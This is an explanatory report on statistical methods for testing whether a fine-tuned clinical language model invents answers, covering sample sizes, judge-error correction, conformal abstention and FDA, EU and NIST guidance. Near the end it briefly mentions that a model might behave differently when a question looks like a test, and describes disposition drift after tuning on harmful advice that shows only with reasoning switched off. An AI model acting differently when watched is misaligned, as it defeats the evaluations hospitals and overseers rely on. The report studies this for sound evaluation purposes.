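The right size for a before-and-after test depends on what the team wants to claim. Suppose a hospital wants to say that its tuned clinical model invents an answer to fewer than 1 in 100 questions outside its knowledge. That claim covers questions nobody has asked yet. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The hospital needs to estimate accuracy on the wider population, and that estimate is less certain.

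### How many questions a claim needs

Let p be the model's true rate of invention. If the test questions are independent draws from the population the hospital cares about, the chance of seeing no inventions in n questions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that invents answers at a rate of 1% or more has at most a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 questions without a failure, so a clean result supports the hospital's claim at 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. As a rule of thumb, a test of n questions with no failures puts the rate below 3/n at the same confidence level.

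By this standard, many published tests are small. Shen and colleagues used 187 questions, so even a perfect score would show only that the rate was below 1.6%.

A test can allow a few failures if it has more questions:

| Inventions found | Questions needed to show a rate below 1% | Questions needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
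| 3 | 773 | about 7,800 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 299 questions, finds one invented answer and then continues to 473, the model has had two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%. Testing many versions causes the same problem on a larger scale. If a team makes 20 versions that each invent answers at a rate of exactly 1%, and tests each on 300 fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

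Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, frame this as a hypothesis test that assumes the model's failure rate is too high unless the data show otherwise. Such a test can certify a bad model or reject a good one, and the 300-question version guards only against the first error. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would fail it 78% of the time. With 2,000 questions and up to 12 invented answers allowed, the same model would pass about 80% of the time, and a model at the limit would still pass less than 5% of the time.

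A 1% limit is also demanding for the small models that organisations often tune. At the 7.3% rate Jung and Gonen measured, Llama 3.1 8B would invent about 22 answers in 300 questions.

### Why rewordings add little

Fifty questions worded six ways each provide less evidence than 300 different questions. If a model declines one question about an unfamiliar drug, it will probably decline the other five versions too, so they add little information.

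With m versions of each question and N prompts in total, the effective number of independent questions is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of two versions of the same question. For 300 prompts made from 50 questions, a clean test gives these limits:

| Correlation between versions | Effective number of questions | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
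| 0.5 | 86 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

A test with no errors can't be used to estimate the correlation between versions of the same question, because every score is the same. The cautious choice is to count each question once, however many versions it has.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much this matters in two well-known tests. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for 2,500 in total. Accounting for this overlap raised the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so the 2,500 problems gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled its standard error.

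Jerry Kaplan (2026) applied the same principle to models fine-tuned on medical advice in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan measured traits such as self-interest rather than abstention, using 30 questions per trait and six wordings of each question. The analysis treated each question as the independent unit. An abstention test of that size with no failures would put the failure rate below 9.5%. Counting all 180 prompts as independent would give a limit of 1.7%, which is far too optimistic.

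Each invented term provides at most one independent observation, however many questions a tester asks about it. Questions about what "levamisole dermatitis" means, when it emerged and where doctors first described it therefore count as one observation. If a tester makes 40 drug names with the same ending, the model may accept or reject them together, so they may provide fewer than 40 independent observations.

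Asking the same question repeatedly also has limited value. In an example where questions vary evenly in difficulty, Miller calculates that a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but that no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the scores steadier, because that changes the behaviour under test.

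Rewordings still help testers find weaknesses. A tester can count a question as failed if the model invents an answer to any of its six versions. If none of 300 questions fails, the result supports a stronger claim, but the test requires 1,800 prompts.

### Comparing the two models question by question

The hospital may also want to know whether tuning made the model worse. Suppose it puts 500 unknown questions to both models. The base model abstains on 480 and the tuned model on 450, and the replies break down as follows:

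| | Tuned model abstains | Tuned model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model abstains | 440 | 40 |
| Base model answers | 10 | 10 |

The 450 questions on which the two models behave alike carry no information about which abstains more. McNemar's test uses only the other 50. If tuning had no overall effect, abstentions lost and abstentions gained should be about equally common, and the statistic measures how far they are from that:

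(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (40 − 10)² / 50 = 18

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A value of 18 or more would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests, so the loss is almost certainly real. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the counts would be eight lost and two gained. By an exact calculation, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time, so the smaller test would be inconclusive.

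The size of the loss matters more to the hospital than its statistical significance. The abstention rate fell by six points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 8.7. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would widen the interval to between 2.9 and 9.1 points. Pairing them narrows the interval only slightly here, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons in controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller.

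A nonsignificant result does not show that tuning was harmless. If the tuned model had lost eight abstentions and gained six, the net loss would be 0.4 points, but the interval would extend to a loss of 1.9 points. A hospital that had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most one point would need to test more questions. Jerry Kaplan recommends always stating how large a change the test could have missed, and running a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If the base model loses ten abstentions and gains ten when asked the same 500 questions twice, the tuned model's ten gains are probably noise.

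Passing the paired test would not establish the hospital's original claim either. The base model in this example answers 4% of the unknown questions, so a tuned model that matched it would still be far above 1%.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

These calculations assume that every score is correct. If a second language model does the scoring, its error rate can be as high as the rate it is measuring.

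The correction needs two figures, which a tester can estimate by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. Sensitivity is the share of invented answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of proper abstentions that it leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

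true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of replies, the true rate of inventions is 0.03 / 0.92, or about 3.3%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 33 are inventions, and the judge catches 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 967 proper abstentions, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

The corrected figure is only as reliable as the estimates of the judge's errors. Suppose the judge scored 3,000 replies, and people checked its verdicts on 100 inventions and 200 abstentions. The interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend then runs from 0% to 5.6%. With 2,000 checked abstentions, it runs from 2.1% to 4.5%. Checking more inventions would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms among the many abstentions.

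*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when judges compared pairs of chatbots, the Rogan-Gladen formula gave intervals too wide to be informative, while other estimators gave much tighter ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues in effect counter that such estimators can be biased when the replies people checked differ in kind from those in the test, as they do when a tester checks the judge on the base model's replies and then uses it on the tuned model's. Neither approach helps if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes between the two models, as happened with string matching in Shen's study, so the tester should check the judge separately on each model's replies.

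If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the false alarms cancel when the tester subtracts one model's rate from the other's. But the measured difference is still smaller than the true one. With the figures above, it is 0.92 times the true difference, so a true loss of six points would appear as about 5.5.

Certifying a rate below 1% with this judge is close to impossible. In the test that Feng and colleagues propose, the tester converts the 1% limit into a limit on flagged replies (0.03 + 0.92 × 0.01, or 3.9%) and then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With 10,000 judged replies, and with human checks on 1,000 abstentions and 100 inventions, the margin is about 0.9 points, so the model passes only if the judge flags less than 3.0% of its replies. A model that never invented anything would still have about 3% of its replies flagged by mistake, so it would fail about half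 the time.

It takes less work to have people read every flagged reply. In a test of about 300 questions, the judge would wrongly flag only about nine replies from a model that never invented an answer. Human readers can dismiss these false alarms, which leaves only the 5% of invented answers that the judge misses. The tester can make up for those by asking 314 questions instead of 299.

### From the test rate to errors in use

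The test measures how often the model invents an answer when it doesn't know. How often its users get a wrong answer also depends on how many of their questions fall outside its knowledge:

overall error rate = u × (error rate on unknown questions) + (1 − u) × (error rate on known questions)

where u is the share of unknown questions. The table compares two made-up models. Model A invents answers to 10% of unknown questions and gets 1% of known ones wrong. Model B invents answers to only 1% of unknown questions but has lost more facts, and gets 3% of known ones wrong.

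| Share of unknown questions in use | Model A, overall errors | Model B, overall errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 2.0% |

Model A makes fewer errors than model B when fewer than about 18% of the questions are unknown. A test split evenly between known and unknown questions would favour model B, and could lead a hospital to choose the worse model for its staff.

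The hospital can estimate the share by sampling real questions and sorting them by asking the model each one several times. Many will be partly known, so a careful estimate would give them a separate row. The share may change after launch, for instance if doctors look up routine matters elsewhere and bring the model only the hard cases. Overall rates also don't reflect how much harm each error does, since an invented dose for an unfamiliar drug may be more dangerous than several wrong dates.

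### Setting a threshold for abstention

A team can add software that withholds answers when the model seems unsure, instead of relying on the model's own refusals. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose the uncertainty cut-off with a statistical guarantee.

For each question, the model produces its most probable answer and ten random samples. The score is the number of samples that agree with the main answer, as judged by the model itself. If the score is below a threshold λ, the software replies that it doesn't know. To set λ, the team runs n calibration questions with known answers and takes the lowest threshold for which

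n/(n + 1) × L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the error rate the team will tolerate and L(λ) is the share of all calibration questions that get a wrong answer at that threshold. An abstention never counts as wrong. With 999 questions and a tolerance of 5%, the rule allows at most 49 wrong answers. In this made-up case the team would set the threshold at eight:

| Agreeing samples required | Questions answered | Wrong answers |
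|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 240 |
| 6 | 760 | 71 |
| 7 | 700 | 52 |
| 8 | 620 | 41 |
| 9 | 510 | 24 |

The researchers tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With a tolerance of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 6.5% of the puzzles wrongly and abstained on 11.2%. When they used the answer's probability as the score instead, the system abstained more often (21.9%) and still gave more wrong answers (8.4%).

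The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold may do worse than α. The researchers also describe stricter rules whose guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The tolerance also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system abstains on, rather than as a share of the answers users see. In the table, 41 wrong answers are 4.1% of the 999 questions but 6.6% of the 620 answers. A system that abstained on 90% of questions and got half of the rest wrong would meet a 5% tolerance. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses related mathematics to bound errors among the verdicts given by a language model that grades other models' answers. A clinician reading an answer would want the same kind of bound.

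Agreement between samples also can't reveal an error the model repeats every time. Pletenev's model, for example, kept answering "Alençon", so its samples would probably have agreed. The calibration rule counts such answers as wrong, so the guarantee still holds, but the threshold may have to rise until the system answers almost nothing.

Most importantly, the method assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that a new question could equally well have been in the calibration set. So if the threshold was set on examination questions, the guarantee does not apply to the questions doctors ask on a ward.

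Fine-tuning breaks the assumption even if the questions stay the same, because the scores come from the model. Suppose the model used to give scattered answers to 60 of the 999 questions and fell below the threshold on them, but after tuning it gives the same false answer to each in at least eight samples. If nothing else changes, wrong answers rise from 41 to 101, or 10.1%, twice the tolerance. The decline in self-assessment that Fu and colleagues measured makes this a realistic worry. After each fine-tuning, the team has to run the calibration questions through the new model and set the threshold again. It can reuse the questions only if it kept them out of the training data.

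### What official bodies ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical models that count as medical devices. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance for makers who expect to modify an AI-enabled device after it reaches the market. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that a predetermined change control plan describes the modifications and how the maker will assess them, and notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding. Fox reports in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance* that changes that follow an authorised plan don't need a new marketing submission.

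This arrangement suits repeated fine-tuning well. A maker could plan to retrain its model on new treatment guidelines every quarter and commit to releasing each version only if it passes a fixed test. The test would check whether the model has lost facts it knew or started answering questions it used to decline, but the maker would have to propose it.

A separate FDA draft covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, says the 67-page document covers topics including risks and data systems. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says the agency expects validation across representative populations and monitoring after release for problems such as drift. An FDA agenda lists the final version as planned guidance.

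Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article sets no minimum, so a provider could report accuracy on answerable questions and leave out how the model handles unanswerable ones. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Whether fine-tuning counts as one depends partly on whether the provider planned for it in the original assessment.

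Providers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

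NIST's voluntary guidance comes closest to the tests described here. The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) says a system should be able to "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Abstention is an obvious way to do that, although the profile sets no rate for it. The profile advises organisations to reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning and to verify the citations in its outputs. It also notes that access to the untuned model helps show what the tuning changed.

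NIST's newer *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on how to test language models automatically, and acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft leaves out a system's own confidence. It recommends recording that confidence and comparing it with the system's results, since most of the AI agents the researchers studied could not predict which tasks they would fail. This would be a step towards testing abstention, though a model can report low confidence and still answer.

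None of these bodies sets a minimum abstention rate or a maximum rate of invented answers, so a team that follows all their advice still has to decide whether a 1% rate of invented answers is low enough.

### Invented questions or trials in use

The main reasons to rely on invented questions are practical. The tester knows that the model can't have learned the answers, can easily write 3,000 independent questions, and can repeat the test with new ones after every fine-tuning. Abstention on invented names also correlates fairly well with abstention on rare real ones.

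The same evidence would be hard to collect from a trial in use. If 10% of doctors' questions fall outside the model's knowledge, a trial needs about 3,000 questions to include 300 of these. An expert who spent ten minutes checking each answer would need 500 hours. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 30,000 questions and 5,000 hours. Fine-tuning the model again would make much of that evidence out of date.

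But a test of invented questions can't show what share of real questions concern facts the model doesn't know, or whether doctors notice when it makes something up. It may also miss failures that depend on how people phrase things. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models more than 500 times in total and found that agents often handled technical faults but failed when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. NIST also recommends evaluation in real-world scenarios to find problems that controlled tests miss. Its draft *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives organisations a method for building assessments around their own goals. NIST's ARIA pilot combined expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

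A model might also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Jerry Kaplan checked for this and found no sign that it affected the results, but could not rule it out.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on trials alone. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning switched on, a copy whose training advice was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers clearly shifted. A trial with reasoning on would have missed this shift, which would then have appeared in real use if the hospital later switched reasoning off to save money. The experiment did not measure abstention, but *DeclineCraft* found that switching reasoning on or off changes that too. Controlled tests can cover every setting the hospital might use, not just those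 in use during a trial.

Invented questions can justify rejecting a model but not approving one. If a clinical model makes up treatments for 10% of nonexistent diseases, the hospital doesn't need to try it on real cases. If it passes, the hospital can begin a trial in which the model answers real questions but clinicians see its replies only after making their own decisions. The trial can focus on what invented questions don't measure, such as the share of real questions that ask about facts the model doesn't know and the wording doctors use. A few hundred cases may be enough for a first estimate of both.
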